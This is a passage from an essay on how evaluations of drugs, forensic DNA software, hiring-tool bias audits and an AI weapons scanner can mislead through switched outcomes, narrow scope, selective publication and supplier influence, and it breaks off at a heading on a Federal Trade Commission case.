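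Paroxetine did not clearly beat the placebo on either measure. About 67% of patients responded to paroxetine and 55% to the placebo, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.11). But Keller and colleagues' 2001 paper also reported "remission", which kept the cut-off of 8 and dropped the alternative of halving the score. Remission rates were 63% on paroxetine and 46% on the placebo (p = 0.02). The paper concluded that paroxetine was effective for adolescents.

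Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*, counted 27 outcomes that the researchers had tested. Paroxetine did significantly better on four, none of which was in the protocol. With 27 independent outcomes, a useless drug would have about a 50% chance of at least one significant result in its favour. Four such results would be surprising if the outcomes were independent, but several measured much the same thing in the same patients, so one chance difference could produce several significant results.

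*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using the original protocol and the company's own records. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo (p = 0.20). Neither drug beat the placebo on any outcome set in advance. The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine than the 2001 paper had reported. That paper had classified such events as "emotional lability", a label few readers would take to include a suicide attempt.

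The reanalysts were independent of the manufacturer, but some had worked for people suing it over paroxetine. Accepting their result on effectiveness requires little trust in them, because it is based on outcomes the company chose before the trial. Their count of harms required more judgement.

### Measures that stand in for the real goal

A metric can be fixed in advance and still measure the wrong thing. Drug trials often use a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because it changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government funded, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats. Two of the drugs would have looked successful if judged by heartbeats alone, but of about 1,500 patients in the main comparison, 63 died on those drugs and 26 died on the placebo.

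Response time plays the same role for ShotSpotter. SoundThinking describes saving lives as the system's greatest use, and New York's police defend it partly because it gets officers to the scene sooner. The Comptroller found that in June 2023 officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than 911 calls about outdoor shots, far short of the 5 minutes claimed in public data. In *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*, Cook and Soliman found that median response times fell by 1.2 minutes during a one-year pilot in the North Carolina city, but they could not draw a conclusion about gun violence. Arriving a minute sooner could save someone who is bleeding heavily, but response times can't show whether this happens often enough to justify the cost.

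### Questions to ask about a headline figure

A percentage is much easier to judge when the raw counts are published with it, because readers can then recalculate it using a different rule for what the denominator includes. If a supplier or customer publishes only the percentage, readers have to accept the rule it chose.

An error count depends on who reports the errors, whether they are able to notice them, and who judges their reports. Staff who use a product may be unable to recognise a false alarm, or may find it too much trouble to report one.

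A buyer can check how much unclear cases matter by calculating the evaluation's score twice, counting them all as successes and then all as failures. If the product looks worth buying either way, the rule for scoring them hardly matters. If the answer changes, the buyer needs better evidence on those cases before relying on any single score.

A metric is less credible if the people who set it already knew the results. Khan and Carriquiry cite trial testimony suggesting that high error rates in firearms work were part of the reason for changing how examiners' inconclusive findings were treated. A dated protocol or pre-registration guards against this kind of change, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible metric, as shown by New York's police, who had their formula in a signed contract before the supplier sent the alerts it measured.

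## Scope: which uses and groups are left untested

An evaluation can be accurate about every case it covers and still lead readers to trust the product too much in other cases. A crime laboratory might test DNA software on mixtures from three people, then use it on a mixture from five. An employer might rely on an audit of a hiring tool that compared men with women but did not cover disability.

### What DNA software computes

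At each location that a DNA test examines, a person has two genetic variants, called alleles, one from each parent. The alleles show up as peaks on a chart, and more DNA generally makes a taller peak. In an example from SWGDAM's 2025 guidelines, two people have left the alleles 27, 30 and 33. One person may have 27 and 30 and the other 30 and 33, or one may have 27 and 33 and the other two copies of 30. The software gives more weight to combinations that fit the peaks better, and uses those weights to calculate the likelihood ratio for a suspect. If the analyst specifies that a victim with 27 and 30 is certainly in the mixture, the software may put nearly all the weight on 30 and 33 for the other person.

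Each extra contributor to a DNA mixture adds possible combinations of alleles. When there is very little DNA, some alleles fail to appear. A person who left more DNA can hide one who left less, and relatives are hard to tell apart because they share many alleles. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* that NIST's draft review of the field listed more than 20 such factors.

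Leading programs can give different results under difficult conditions. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Greenspoon and others that made 152 comparisons with both STRmix and TrueAllele. The two likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 in 52% of comparisons, but differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26%. Most of these gaps would not have changed the conclusion, and the researchers considered the difference informative in only 14 comparisons (9%). In the worst case, a four-person mixture with a degraded minor contributor, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of at least a million in favour of the person's presence, while TrueAllele gave one of at least ten million against it.

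A validation on one instrument is also poor evidence about results from another. In another study that Butler and colleagues describe, researchers ran the same samples through a rapid DNA machine and a laboratory's standard instrument, and analyzed both sets of results with the same software. For 9 of 30 samples, the likelihood ratios appeared to differ by a factor of at least ten billion.

A laboratory can also have suitable samples and equipment but use the result to answer the wrong question. The likelihood ratio concerns whose DNA is in the sample, not how it got there. Butler and colleagues point out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch could produce similar ratios, although the bloodstain may be far more informative about a crime. Testing the software on prepared mixtures, however many, cannot validate the use of its results as evidence that a suspect committed an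 assault.

### Who validated TrueAllele

Abebe and colleagues checked who wrote the eight TrueAllele validation studies listed in NIST's draft. Mark Perlin, the chief executive of TrueAllele's supplier, Cybergenetics, co-wrote seven. The eighth includes thanks to Perlin and two of the company's employees for their guidance and comments.

A supplier's scientists may be best able to run a complicated program properly, and their involvement doesn't make the results wrong. But they have a commercial interest in the studies appearing to cover a wide range of cases. Cybergenetics states that validation studies have tested TrueAllele on samples with up to 10 unknown contributors. A laboratory that has tried it only on mixtures of four people still has no evidence of how its own analysts and equipment would perform with ten.

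In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology took a much narrower view of what researchers had established about such software. For complex mixtures, the advisers accepted its validity only when there were three contributors and the person of interest had left at least 20% of the DNA. They complained that the few studies of four or five contributors often used DNA from only a few sets of people, and sometimes just one. They also wanted further studies to be done by, or at least include, researchers with no connection to the developers and no stake in the outcome.

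### Thirty-one laboratories pool their tests

The main reply came from STRmix's developers and customers. Bright, Richards and colleagues (2018), in *Internal validation of STRmix™*, combined internal validation data from 31 laboratories, 28 of which already used the program in casework while the other three were preparing to. The laboratories supplied 2,825 mixtures of known composition, made with eight DNA kits.

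| Apparent number of contributors | Mixtures | Different sets of people |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,591 | 205 |
| Four | 1,136 | 132 |
| Five | 98 | 14 |

The number of contributors is "apparent" because each laboratory estimated it as it would in casework. The laboratories often underestimated it, and correctly counted five contributors in only 36% of five-person mixtures. Underestimates usually made little difference or wrongly excluded a true contributor. When the researchers assumed one contributor too many for one laboratory's mixtures, the ratios for true contributors tended to fall, and fewer non-contributors were ruled out completely.

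For each mixture, the researchers calculated a likelihood ratio for every true contributor and for 10,000 simulated non-contributors. The program separated the two groups well when a contributor had left plenty of DNA. With less DNA or more contributors, the ratios moved towards 1, as they should when the evidence is weak.

False support for non-contributors was rare. In theory, an unrelated person should get a ratio of 10,000 or more at most once in 10,000 comparisons. That would allow up to 2,000 such results in the roughly 20 million comparisons, but the paper lists 20. The highest ratio was about 506,000.

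These results are good evidence that the advisers' limits were too strict for STRmix in laboratories like these. In 2,293 of the mixtures, at least one person contributed less than 20% of the DNA. The number of laboratories also makes it unlikely that the program worked only because of one laboratory's staff or equipment.

### What the pooled data leave open

The evidence on five-person mixtures is much thinner than it looks from the total. Only six of the 31 laboratories supplied any mixtures that appeared to have five contributors, and one of them supplied 55 of the 98 such mixtures. The 98 came from only 14 sets of people, so the advisers' complaint about too few donors is still partly valid. About a third of the laboratories also made all their four-person mixtures from a single set of people. Pooling the laboratories' data makes up for this in the overall result, but not in each laboratory's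 own validation, which the laboratory must rely on in court.

The study includes little data on relatives. The simulated non-contributors were unrelated to the people in the mixtures, and only one laboratory examined a family group, of two parents and their two children. Two full siblings have at least a one in four chance of inheriting the same pair of alleles at any location, so an innocent brother of a true contributor is far more likely to fit a mixture than a stranger is. The 20 million comparisons with strangers are therefore of little help to a defendant who blames his brother.

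The researchers also generated all the simulated people from the FBI's figures for how common each allele is among Caucasians, and used the same figures to calculate every ratio. An allele that is rare in one population can be common in another, which changes how often an innocent person will match by chance. The software can use figures for other populations, but this experiment did not test how often it would give false support to people from those populations.

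The experiment also could not directly check the enormous likelihood ratios that juries sometimes hear. Buckleton and others, quoted by Butler and colleagues, note that checking a ratio of a billion takes more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors, unless researchers use a statistical shortcut. Bright and colleagues' own results show this difficulty, because the average ratio for non-contributors was 0.12 when it should have been about 1. They attribute the shortfall to the simulation never producing the rare profiles that would have scored highest.

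Because the researchers knew who had contributed to each sample, they could also correct mistakes that might have survived in casework. They investigated true contributors whom the program had excluded despite a fairly large amount of DNA. In some cases someone had supplied the wrong reference profile, so the researchers fixed it and recalculated. In others, the instrument had failed to separate two neighbouring alleles, so they left that location out of the analysis. This was reasonable in a test of the software, but a laboratory with a real sample doesn't know who contributed and may have no reason to look again. The published results therefore reflect the performance of the software more closely than that of the whole process that produces evidence.

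### How independent the reply was

The press release *FBI Validates STRmix™ for use on up to Five-Person Mixtures* connects three scientists with the development of STRmix: John Buckleton and Jo-Anne Bright of ESR, a New Zealand research institute, and Duncan Taylor of Forensic Science South Australia. All three are among the pooled study's 46 authors, with Bright listed first and Buckleton last. ESR staff also ran the analyses. Most of the other authors worked for the laboratories that supplied the data.

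According to the paper, STRmix's developers neither generated nor chose the laboratories' data, and they removed no results. If so, they could not have picked only favorable mixtures. But the choice of laboratories could still have biased the results in the program's favor, since every laboratory had adopted it or was about to. The sample would not include a laboratory that had tried STRmix and rejected it.

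The study partly met the advisers' request because it included many people who hadn't developed the program. But most of the laboratories had past cases that depended on STRmix, so they had a stake in the outcome. The FBI's own validation, which covered 277 mixtures of two to five people, has the same weakness. Buckleton and Bright co-wrote it, and the press release quotes Buckleton saying that it "largely meets" the advisers' requirements.

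Still, authorship matters less here than in a study that depended on opinion. The laboratories knew who had contributed to each mixture, so an outsider with the profiles and the software could repeat the calculations. They would contribute most by testing different cases, such as siblings or five-person mixtures from many more donors. Defence experts have sought access to the software partly to run such tests.

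### Who sets the limits

NIST's final review, published in December 2024, set no new limits to replace the advisers'. Butler and colleagues had set out to assess the methods' reliability, and collected 72 published articles on the software along with the laboratories' summaries. After public comments on the draft, they concluded that an overall verdict was not feasible, largely because there are no true likelihood ratios to check against. They call this kind of software the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but consider it inappropriate to apply general statements about its reliability to a particular case. An expert assessing a case needs results from known samples of similar complexity.

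This rule is sensible, but under SWGDAM's 2025 guidelines the laboratory largely decides what counts as similar. It must have procedures for deciding which DNA results it will not use for comparisons, and for handling data that the program can't accommodate, such as a mixture with too many contributors. Its internal validation must support its decisions about which results to use.

Newer drafts give more advice on choosing samples. Under SWGDAM's draft *Validation Guidelines for DNA Analysis Methods* (2026), laboratories would test mixtures with as many contributors as they intend to interpret in casework. SWGDAM's draft module on this software adds that they should include samples that may be unsuitable for the software. Testing such samples helps a laboratory find where a program becomes unreliable. But the module leaves each laboratory to decide which studies are relevant.

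In *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*, Perlin (2025) objects that the proposals centre on problems that arise in validating STRmix and neglect other approaches. Perlin has an interest in the guidance because he sells a competing product, but the objection is plausible. If the guidance focuses on the weak points of the most popular program, customers of other programs may test the wrong things.

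Courts can enforce the limits, as they did in *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, but only if someone notices that the sample falls outside what was validated.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

Deployers have even more control over scope under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. But the employer or supplier can choose and pay the auditor.

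The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool puts forward 80 of the men (40%) and 30 of the women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, a guideline called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

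Auditors must calculate impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law does not require any for age or disability. Suppose 20 of the 300 applicants are disabled, and the tool puts forward one of them (5%) and 109 of the other 280 (39%). Disabled applicants would have an impact ratio of 0.13, but the published audit could look the same as if they had been treated equally. Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

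The audit doesn't have to examine whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants by lottery would be useless for that purpose, but its impact ratios would be close to 1 in a large enough sample. An employer that cites a good audit as proof that a tool works is therefore using the audit outside its scope.

An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, and the pooled result can hide problems at each of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two firms that use the same hiring tool. The tool selects 50 men and 30 women at the first firm, and 30 men and 50 women at the second. The pooled impact ratio is exactly 1, but women at the first firm and men at the second each have a ratio of 0.6.

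### Employers who decide that the law doesn't apply

An employer needs an audit only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. An employer that considers the score alongside an interview and a CV can decide that none of these applies, and outsiders can rarely see how much weight the score gets.

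Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used tools the law covers and others may have decided that theirs were exempt. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer has complied.

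Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two about these tools in about two years. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcement because rejected candidates may not know that software scored them.

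### The pymetrics audit

Academic auditors with deep access to a product can face the same problem if they and the supplier agree on a narrow set of questions. The company pymetrics sold employers a screening tool based on short computer games. The company trained a model on the game results of an employer's successful staff, then had applicants play the same games to see how closely they resembled those staff. It paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit the system, and Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) reports the results.

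The researchers could examine pymetrics' source code and data, far more than most outside evaluators get, and were allowed to publish their findings. They and the company agreed on the audit's questions in advance, and the system passed. The questions were mainly whether the software checked each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it, as pymetrics said it did, and whether a mistake or a dishonest employee could defeat that check.

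Half of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, and critics objected both to the company's involvement and to the narrow questions. The narrow questions seem the more serious problem. Access to the code made the answers fairly convincing, whoever paid for them, but the audit did not establish whether the games identified people who would do the job well, or whether they were fair to applicants with disabilities. For example, a slow reaction in a game could reflect a motor impairment that has no bearing on an accountant's work. An entirely independent team asking the same questions would not have tested either of these.

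## Publication: which results are reported

A commissioner who sets a hard and fair test can still mislead people by choosing which results they see. In the hospital example from the first section, a pass lost most of its value as evidence because the commissioner ran the test five times and published only a pass. A short calculation gives this loss for any test and number of runs.

### What a pass is worth when failures stay hidden

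Suppose a working product passes a test with probability a, and a failing product passes with probability b. With a single test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of a/b. Now suppose the commissioner runs the test k times and shows only the best result. A working product fails every time with probability (1 − a)^k, so the commissioner has a pass to show with probability 1 − (1 − a)^k. The same holds for a failing product, with b in place of a. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass is therefore

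(1 − (1 − a)^k) / (1 − (1 − b)^k)

The table gives this ratio for a test that working products pass 80% of the time.

| Tests run (k) | Ratio if failing products pass 20% of the time | Ratio if failing products pass 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 2.5 |

After ten runs of the more lenient test, 89% of products that should fail will have passed at least once, so a pass means very little. A pass picked from ten runs of the stricter test is better evidence, but it is still weaker than a pass from a single run of the lenient test.

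Buyers who see the failures as well as the passes can reach the opposite conclusion about a product. Suppose a buyer initially gives the product a 50% chance of working, and the commissioner runs a lenient test three times, getting one pass and two failures. A buyer who believes the pass was the only result will raise the probability to 80%. A buyer who knows only that it was the best of three results should raise it to 67%. A buyer who sees all three results should lower it to 20%, because the two failures outweigh the pass.

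The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the commissioner reuses the same samples, the results will tend to agree, so hiding some of them misleads the reader less. But k can be much larger than the number of studies. A commissioner who runs one study and then picks the most flattering of ten thresholds or patient groups has had up to ten chances to pass.

A deployer choosing between suppliers can test many products while giving each only one chance to pass. If a hospital tests ten alarms once each and buys one that passed, the ratio is still 4. But if it buys the alarm with the highest score, it should expect a somewhat lower score in use, because the highest scorer of ten has usually had some luck.

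### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that hiding results shouldn't work. Suppose every supplier has a test score that it can prove at no cost and can't lie about, but may keep to itself. If buyers assume that a silent supplier's product is average, every supplier with an above-average score will publish. The suppliers still silent are then worse than average, so buyers lower their estimate. Now the best of those suppliers gain by publishing, which lowers the estimate again. This continues until only the worst suppliers have a reason to stay silent, and buyers can take silence to mean a bad score.

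The argument depends on buyers knowing that a score exists. With the lenient test above, if buyers know that a supplier ran one test and would have published a pass, silence lowers the chance that the product works from 50% to 20%. If they think the chance that the supplier ran a test is one in two, silence lowers it only to 40%. If they think that chance is one in ten, silence lowers it only to 48%, and the supplier loses almost nothing by hiding a failure.

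A supplier with one pass and nine failures can hide its failures more easily than a supplier that publishes nothing, because it can publish the pass and appear to have disclosed everything. Buyers can't hold the missing results against it unless they know how many tests it ran.

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the selective publication of results the "file drawer problem" (Sparks 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). In his worst case, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers.

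### Drug trials with and without company money

Drug trials offer the best measurements of the problem, and the product's maker usually commissions them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and others, pooled papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

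The reviewers also compared the studies on a standard checklist for bias, which includes whether patients were assigned to the drug at random and whether any dropped out. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on almost every item, and better on blinding, so differences on these items can't explain their more favourable results. The checklist assesses only the studies a reader can see. A well-run trial therefore gets a good rating even if the company ran five more like it and never published them.

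The wording of a paper can also make its results look better than they are. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83), so a reader who skips to the conclusion is more likely to be misled by a sponsored paper.

These ratios don't isolate the effect of sponsorship, because companies may also test better drugs or choose weaker comparators.

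### The same two drugs under different funders

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided both problems by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs, or the same drug against a placebo, but had different funders. Her main analysis covers 509 published randomised trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which drug. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, employed one of the authors, or appeared in the authors' declared conflicts of interest.

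A typical case is Effexor, which Wyeth introduced in 1993 and tested repeatedly against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. With only three trials in the second group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. Oostrom's *Online Appendix* gives response rates for trials that compared only these two drugs. In the seven backed by Effexor's maker, an average of 69% of patients responded to Effexor and 61% to Prozac. In the one trial without that backing, the rates were 70% and 71%.

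Across all the pairs, a drug's advantage over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the trial, averaged 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship by the drug's own maker added 0.17, or 49% of that average. A sponsored drug was 28 percentage points more likely to come top in its trial (the average was 39%) and 10 points more likely to beat the alternative by a statistically significant margin (the average was 24%).

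The gap was largest where rival companies had funded the trials. Sponsorship added 0.25 standard deviations among pairs tested only in industry-funded trials, compared with 0.16 among pairs that also had at least one trial without industry funding. One would expect this if companies tilt results, since each rival would favour its own product, while a university hospital would have no reason to favour either.

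The 49% figure is towards the high end of Oostrom's estimates. The effect falls from 0.17 to 0.10 if either larger trials are given more weight or trials from before 1991 are excluded. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which could be due to chance. There were also few independent trials against a placebo. Paroxetine, for instance, beat the placebo by 16 percentage points in trials its maker sponsored and by 2 points in the only trial its maker didn't sponsor.

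### How much hidden trials explain

Oostrom concludes that unpublished trials account for most of the sponsorship effect and trial design for little of it. There is good evidence that unpublished trials contribute to the effect, but weaker evidence that they account for most of it.

She found results for 77 unpublished trials in sources such as regulators' files and company records. Trials were much more likely to be published when a sponsored drug did well, while results for other drugs made little difference to publication. In the unpublished trials that nobody had registered, sponsorship was associated with results about 0.18 standard deviations worse, the opposite of the pattern in journals. If companies were running trials that favoured their drugs and then publishing at random, sponsored drugs should have done better in the unpublished trials too.

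Adding those 77 unpublished trials to the analysis once each removes only about 20% of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom also estimated how many trials were missing from her data. Her data contained results for 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, which suggests that about four trials exist for each one she had. Counting each of the 77 four times shrinks the effect by about 50%. If there are four times as many trials in total as in her data, and all the missing ones resemble the 77, the effect shrinks by about 90%.

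The word "most" is based on the last figure, which comes from copying each unpublished trial 19 times. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation with large errors. Some of the missing trials may never have finished, and those that did might not resemble the ones that were found. The evidence suggests that unpublished trials explain at least a fifth of the effect and possibly nearly all of it.

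Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair had similar doses, lengths, numbers of patients and severity of illness. Oostrom estimates that these and other recorded design features explain 4% of the effect, but the confidence interval extends to 45%, and she had no data on some features that could matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients. Her method also deliberately excludes the choice of comparator, and she found that sponsors tended to choose weaker comparators.

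### Regulators' files and medical journals

A more direct way to find hidden trials is to check the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials, and the agency receives the plans before the trials begin. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals. Turner had reviewed company applications at the FDA.

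The files covered 74 trials, about half of which the FDA judged positive. According to Brain Blogger's *Publication Bias in Reporting Drug Efficacy* (2008), companies left 31% of the trials unpublished, and 94% of the published ones appeared positive, so even a doctor who read every journal would have thought these drugs rarely failed a trial.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise, under the same title, for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

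| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials without a positive result | 37 | 15 |
| Of those, openly reported as such | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Average benefit over placebo, according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average benefit over placebo, according to the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The benefits are given in standard deviations. Selective publication in journals exaggerated the older drugs' effect by about a third and the newer drugs' by about a fifth. Even in the FDA's files, the drugs worked better than a placebo on average, though the benefit was modest.

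The improvement was uneven. For two of the newer drugs, the companies reported every trial openly. For vilazodone, the FDA had seven trials, five of which had failed, but journals had published only the two positive ones. If a working antidepressant succeeds in half its trials, which is roughly the record of these drugs, and a useless one succeeds in 5%, the two published trials alone give a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the drug working, while all seven give a ratio of about 4.

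The manufacturer could reply that several of the failed trials used doses that the FDA didn't go on to approve. This has some merit, because the exaggeration for the newer drugs almost disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted a narrower range of doses. But a doctor would still want to know about five failed trials, and could have judged whether the dose explained the failures.

Two trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, show that trials can be published without being reported openly. Neither had a significant result when analyzed as planned. The published paper pooled the trials and used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, which produced a significant benefit. The abstract left out the separate results, which first appeared on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the benefit was 0.10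 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means publicly recording a study's design and main outcomes before anyone knows the results. This makes it harder to switch outcomes later. It also lets readers count the trials, which removes the main obstacle to inferring that unpublished results were bad. If a company registered three trials, finished them all and published one pass, a reader can guess that the other two failed.

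Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials that weren't registered before the first patient enrolled. Oostrom estimates that sponsorship added 0.22 standard deviations to a drug's reported advantage in trials published before the rule took effect. The estimated effect is about 0.07 in trials published later, and zero among registered trials.

Neither comparison proves that registration caused the drop. Some of the difference comes from old trials, since excluding those from before 1991 reduces the overall effect a good deal. Norms were changing anyway, and a 2007 US law began requiring companies to post results. Only 12% of Oostrom's drug groups were from registered trials, so the estimate for them is imprecise. Still, the change has the size and direction one would expect if hiding trials had been a large part of the problem.

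A study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) supports the same conclusion for trials that no company commissioned. They examined 55 large trials of treatments and preventive measures for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became available, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. An obvious explanation is that researchers who had to name their main outcome in advance could no longer pick the best one afterwards. However, ordinary care for heart patients also improved over the period, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. If registration was the main cause, public funding hadn't been enough to stop researchers with nothing to sell from choosing flattering outcomes, perhaps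 because journals and colleagues prefer positive findings.

The rules are also easy to ignore. The US law requires results within a year of a trial's main completion date, but Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of trials comply. She also cites a report that nobody had yet paid a fine. Turner and colleagues estimate that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. They add that many journals that officially support registration still publish trials registered late or not at all.

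Registration may work less well for product evaluations than for drugs. Depression trials nearly all use the same few rating scales, so a switched outcome is easy to notice. Oostrom notes that registries in economics, where researchers have fewer standard outcomes and no duty to register, have arguably achieved less. Tests of police software or school scanners resemble economics studies more than drug trials in this respect. A supplier or deployer can also run a private trial first and register only the version it expects to pass.

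Even a bare list of the tests that deployers run would be progress. Crime laboratories, for example, rarely publish their software validations, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a laboratory validated a program once or changed the settings until it passed.

### A weapons scanner and a university centre

A published report can also leave out some of a test's results. Schools, stadiums and hospitals use Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner from Evolv Technology that uses AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects such as keys and phones. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanner in 2021 and published a report in March 2022 with an average score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv described the centre as "a trusted, fully independent third party".

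Evolv had paid for the test, according to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*. IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, obtained more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts, including a draft contract that names Evolv as the sponsor. Two people familiar with the costs put the price of the test at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two lunches at the centre's events, at a list price of $10,000 each. The published report didn't disclose that the supplier had paid for the evaluation.

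Evolv shaped the test in advance. It wrote the first draft of the scoring criteria from a template the centre sent, and delivered the final version the day before the scanner was first tested with a weapon. The criteria gave equal weight to detecting knives and to having an icon that shows a lost connection. The centre asked Evolv whether to include a feature that checks visitors for fever, and left it out when Evolv declined.

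When the first draft of the report arrived, an Evolv executive complained that the results "appear lower than expected". At least 14 drafts followed, with tracked changes by Evolv's staff, and the report lost more than half its pages. It eventually had a public version and a full version that Evolv controlled. In the public version, a warning that umbrellas and similar items "will" cause false alerts was changed to say that they "may". The centre did refuse one request, made the day before publication, to delete a mediocre score for the scanner's audible alarm.

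The full version had much more to interest a buyer:

- The scanner detected 53% of knives overall and none of some types, at one of its highest sensitivity settings. Knife detection scored 1.3 out of 3.
- It detected very small pistols 92% of the time. WCNC Charlotte, a broadcaster that also examined the report, describes two misses with one kind of gun, which would mean about 25 attempts, and adds that the scanner caught almost every other gun.
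- An evaluator wrote that it could not detect any metal that doesn't contain iron, such as lead or aluminium.
- The evaluators recommended "full-transparency to potential customers".

IPVM reports that the public version replaced eight separate scores for detecting metal objects with their average, 2.7. If knives were one of the eight, the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. Averaging was enough to hide the failure without changing any of the scores. The documents show deletions, rewording, and one middling score that became "N/A", but no false measurements. The Intercept (2023) therefore went further than the documents support when it wrote that Evolv had "doctored" the results.

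The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-fifths. Even a quarter would be a serious problem for a company whose chief executive had said its systems "have the signatures for all the weapons that are out there".

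### The case for secrecy

Evolv told IPVM that a public list of weaknesses would be a blueprint for attackers. It said customers and prospective buyers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement, and it denied asking for changes to scores. The centre said that Evolv's tracked changes were only comments and that the evaluators approved any change to their remarks.

The security argument deserves some weight, since a pupil who knows that knives get through might bring one. It would be a good reason to publish nothing, or to publish a report with a note that the results for particular weapons were left out, but not to advertise an average of 2.84 as validation. Private disclosure also protects only buyers who know there are unpublished results to ask for.

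The school district in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools in March 2022, the month the public report came out. That October, a student carried a knife more than nine inches long past a scanner and stabbed another student. The superintendent told the BBC that the district's investigation found the system was not designed to detect knives. Evolv didn't answer when the BBC asked whether it had told schools about the test results. The district replaced the scanners at that school with metal detectors but said it couldn't afford to do so at the other 12.

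The centre also told IPVM that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which contradicts Evolv's advertising more directly than any of the leaked figures do. Evolv also said in Britain that an independent company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" its system. Metrix NDT replied that it had run tests but that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. Buyers can learn a lot by asking the evaluator whether it agrees with a claim of outside validation.

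A contract could have given Evolv a few weeks to correct factual errors and left the final say over the text to the centre. Contracts between AI developers and outside evaluators also have to settle what the developer can change and who has the final say.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case

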